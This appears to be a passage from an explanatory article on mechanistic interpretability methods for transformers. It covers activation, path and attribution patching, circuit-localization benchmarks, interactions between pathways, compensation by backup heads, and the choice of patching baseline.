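Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it produces on a second input, called the counterfactual. A common test uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The counterfactual might swap the names. Patching estimates how much the difference between the two prompts affects the answer through that component.

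There are two directions. Noising starts from the original input and inserts a counterfactual value, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising starts from the counterfactual and restores an original value, which tests whether the component is sufficient. If Y is the output, x the original input, x′ the counterfactual and M the patched component, then

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, with M from x′)

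denoising effect = Y(x′, with M from x) − Y(x′)

For the subtracting head, noising gives 5 − 0 = 5. Denoising gives 9 − 1 = 8, because restoring the 2 in that head alone produces 6 − 2 + 5 = 9. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the two is an interaction, meaning that the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model computes. In a transformer, the residual connection always carries information around the patched component.

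Path patching replaces a value along one connection and leaves the component's other connections unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a connection's effect as the score of the normal run minus the score with that connection replaced. Path patching is useful when connections have opposite signs. Activation patching of B shows only the net change of −4, whereas path patching shows that one connection subtracts and the other adds.

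### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every connection, and GPT-2 small already has around 10,000 of them, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

estimated change = (counterfactual value − original value) · gradient of the output

One backward pass provides the gradients for every component. The dot product compares a change in activation with the output's sensitivity to it, so it doesn't compare linked units with each other either. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. For the subtracting head, it gives −8 instead of the actual −5 because the output stops falling at zero.

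The errors can be large in real models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a task on which attribution patching explained about 27% of the variance in exact patching scores. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to non-linear steps later in the network. They add a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. Applying it in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. But a second-order term computed at the starting point in the example wouldn't detect the cut-off, because the output is a straight line near 5.

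A popular alternative, called EAP-IG when applied to edges, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. The version with a single gradient is called EAP. In the example, the output falls from 5 to 1 as B moves from 2 to 10 in both heads, so the output never reaches the cut-off. EAP-IG therefore gives the links −8 and +4. These add up to the correct joint change of −4, but −8 is still wrong for changing the subtracting link alone.

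### Circuit localization

Circuit localization is the search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour. ACDC, an early automated method, works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and prunes those with little effect. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections at once, then ranks the connections by these estimates. Other methods learn a mask over the connections.

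One way to test these methods is to build models with known circuits. *InterpBench* (2024) compiles small programs into transformers, then trains new transformers to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. It contains 85 of these models, plus one for a simplified version of the names task.

Nobody knows the true circuits of ordinary language models, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, measure whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour. They patch everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values and compute

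faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the model's preference for the correct answer over the counterfactual one. They plot faithfulness against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises any departure from the full model.

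One of the methods they tested, information flow routes, relies directly on similarity. It includes a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next. The table shows CMD for some of the models and tasks, and lower is better:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
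| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

This is the most direct comparison here between a similarity-based method and approximations of interventions, and the gap is large. But part of the gap may come from the test, which patches in the same kind of counterfactual values that EAP and EAP-IG use. On a model with a known circuit, information flow routes and EAP-IG tied with an AUROC of 0.71, which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Information flow routes also measures similarity between components, not tokens.

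Exact patching of every connection didn't always give the best results. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effect of changing one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

Newer methods patch many components at once. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) repeatedly choose a random circuit size, patch everything outside the circuit and adjust the ranking of components to preserve the answer. In September 2026, their method led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues list this as a flaw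 of the metric.

The order reverses under CMD, which is the more relevant metric for explaining what a model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which scores sets of components by the damage that patching them causes. Across 12 model-task pairs, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka attribution.

On models with known circuits, the main problem is missed connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on 16 InterpBench cases, and missed connections made up 72% to 81% of each method's errors.

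### When two pathways interact

In the example, changing the subtracting link lowers the output by 5, and changing the adding link raises it by 4. These changes sum to −1, but changing both links together lowers the output by 4. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive when this mismatch occurs for two pathways into the same component.

Let u be the component's original input, d₁ and d₂ the changes that patching makes to the two incoming messages, and L(u) the final score as a function of that input. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

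I = L(u + d₁ + d₂) − L(u + d₁) − L(u + d₂) + L(u)

In the example, u = 5, d₁ = −8 and d₂ = 4, so I = 1 − 0 − 9 + 5 = −3. This is also the gap between noising and denoising for the subtracting head.

To see where the interaction comes from, scale the first change by s and the second by r, each between 0 and 1. If L is smooth, differentiating once with respect to s and once with respect to r gives d₁ᵀ∇²L d₂, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. Integrating over all values of s and r gives the exact interaction. For small changes, the matrix hardly varies, so

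I ≈ d₁ᵀQd₂

where Q is the matrix at the original input. Single-edge scores add up to the joint effect for every pair of changes only if L has no such curvature. The formula has the same form as an attention score, with Q in place of the query-key matrix. Two perpendicular changes can therefore interact strongly, and two identical ones may not interact at all. Similarity between messages is no guide to whether they interact.

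The approximation fails at sharp corners. In the example, Q is zero at u = 5 because the cut-off is some distance away, but the interaction is still −3. The definition of I does not require smoothness, so researchers can always measure it with four runs.

Tan and colleagues cite this result as a reason to treat circuit localization as a graph problem. They trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits, giving it the activations and gradients from pairs of prompts. The network passes messages between consecutive connections and predicts which connections belong to the circuit. They also adapted PGExplainer, which learns to score a graph's edges, by training it to find masks that preserve a transformer's output.

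On 16 held-out semi-synthetic cases, the graph network had a median AUROC of 0.946, which fell to 0.926 without message passing. The adapted PGExplainer reached 0.950, but EAP-IG had the highest median. The team also computed AUROC over every possible score threshold instead of ten circuit sizes, and measured precision and recall for circuits no larger than the true one:

| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
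|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Graph network without message passing | 0.858 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The figures are medians, and the AUROC column uses a differently tuned graph network. Precision is low despite the high AUROC because the median true circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections. The older methods do better on most of these measures, but message passing clearly helps the graph network.

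Why it helps is less clear. In their work on hidden interactions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs in the InterpBench repository and found almost no interaction in 99 of them. If the networks trained from these programs are similar, there may be few interactions for message passing to capture. Tan and colleagues also point out that their comparison doesn't show that interactions cause the gain.

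The graph is heterogeneous because it joins different kinds of parts. An attention head and a feed-forward block have different roles, and their features differ in length and meaning, so the method must first convert the features to a common format. The study doesn't measure whether the graph is heterophilous, although its graph network builds on a design from research on heterophilous graphs.

*MINAR* (2026) adapts EAP and EAP-IG to find circuits inside graph neural networks. Researchers could use it on graphs with controlled homophily to test directly whether its estimates get worse when neighbouring nodes differ.

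Patching components in groups can account for interactions, but n components have 2ⁿ possible groups. JuntaLearner learns which groups to test, starting with large ones. On 15 pairs of model and task, it did better with groups than with single components. However, with one fixed setting per model, it scored 0.65, while exact patching of one head at a time scored 0.64, on a scale where 1 means that removing the chosen heads does as much damage as patching all of them. It had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97.

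### Compensation by other components

A component can seem unimportant because another takes over when it is removed. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name in the prompts about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

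To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that looks only at the intact model. When they held the recovered heads at their original outputs, the model compensated much less well. However, researchers must already know the main components to use this method. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

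Another remedy is to hold later components at their original values during the intervention, so they can't respond to it. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' JuntaLearner study, ordinary noising gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Averaging over runs in which various later components were held fixed reversed the order, giving the name movers 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But holding every later component fixed made the learned circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made them more specific to the task but less faithful.

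Redundancy also means there may be no single correct circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the top 200 connections from two attribution methods. The two sets shared an average of 42% of their combined connections, far more than chance would produce. The incomplete overlap is consistent with several circuits doing the same job, but errors in either method could also explain it.

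### The choice of baseline

In the example, setting B to 0 raises A's output by 1, while setting it to 10 lowers the output by 4. B therefore suppresses A relative to a baseline of 0 but supports it relative to a baseline of 10. If B's average across the dataset were 2, replacing B with that average would not change A's output. All three results are correct, but each measures B's effect against a different baseline.

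On the names task with GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do better because the benchmark also uses them for evaluation. They also note that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is easier than choosing between two names in the prompt.

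The direction of patching matters most when the two inputs are very different. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the names and 0.509 when it used a less similar prompt. With the less similar prompt, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was only 0.15.

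It therefore helps to choose pairs that differ only in the property of interest, run both directions and report the baseline. Good pairs are easy to generate from templates, but *Beyond Patching* points out that they are much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour. Even with fixed pairs, a connection's score can change sign from one example to another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that recalculated scores on resampled data and dropped connections with inconsistent signs. The entry was among the best on CMD for several models but did badly on multiple choice with Llama.

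### Unfamiliar activations

A vector of zeros may be unlike anything a component normally produces, so the model's response to it may be weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary inputs. Counterfactual values are safer because the component produces them on a real input, but values from different inputs can still form an impossible combination. In the example, both heads read the same number from B, so no input could give the subtracting head a 10 and the adding head a 2. Path patching creates exactly this state, which produces the output of 0.

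Removing a component can also disturb unrelated parts of the model, because normalisation rescales all the other contributions when one is taken out. Gong and colleagues could identify the backup heads more easily when they kept the normalisation fixed.

Small changes are less likely to create strange states. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their original values to counterfactual ones, and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Gradual changes can also show where a conclusion stops holding. In the example, raising the subtracting head's copy of B from 2 to 4 lowers the output by 2, as the gradient predicts. The prediction stays exact until that copy reaches 7, after which the cut-off at zero changes the answer.
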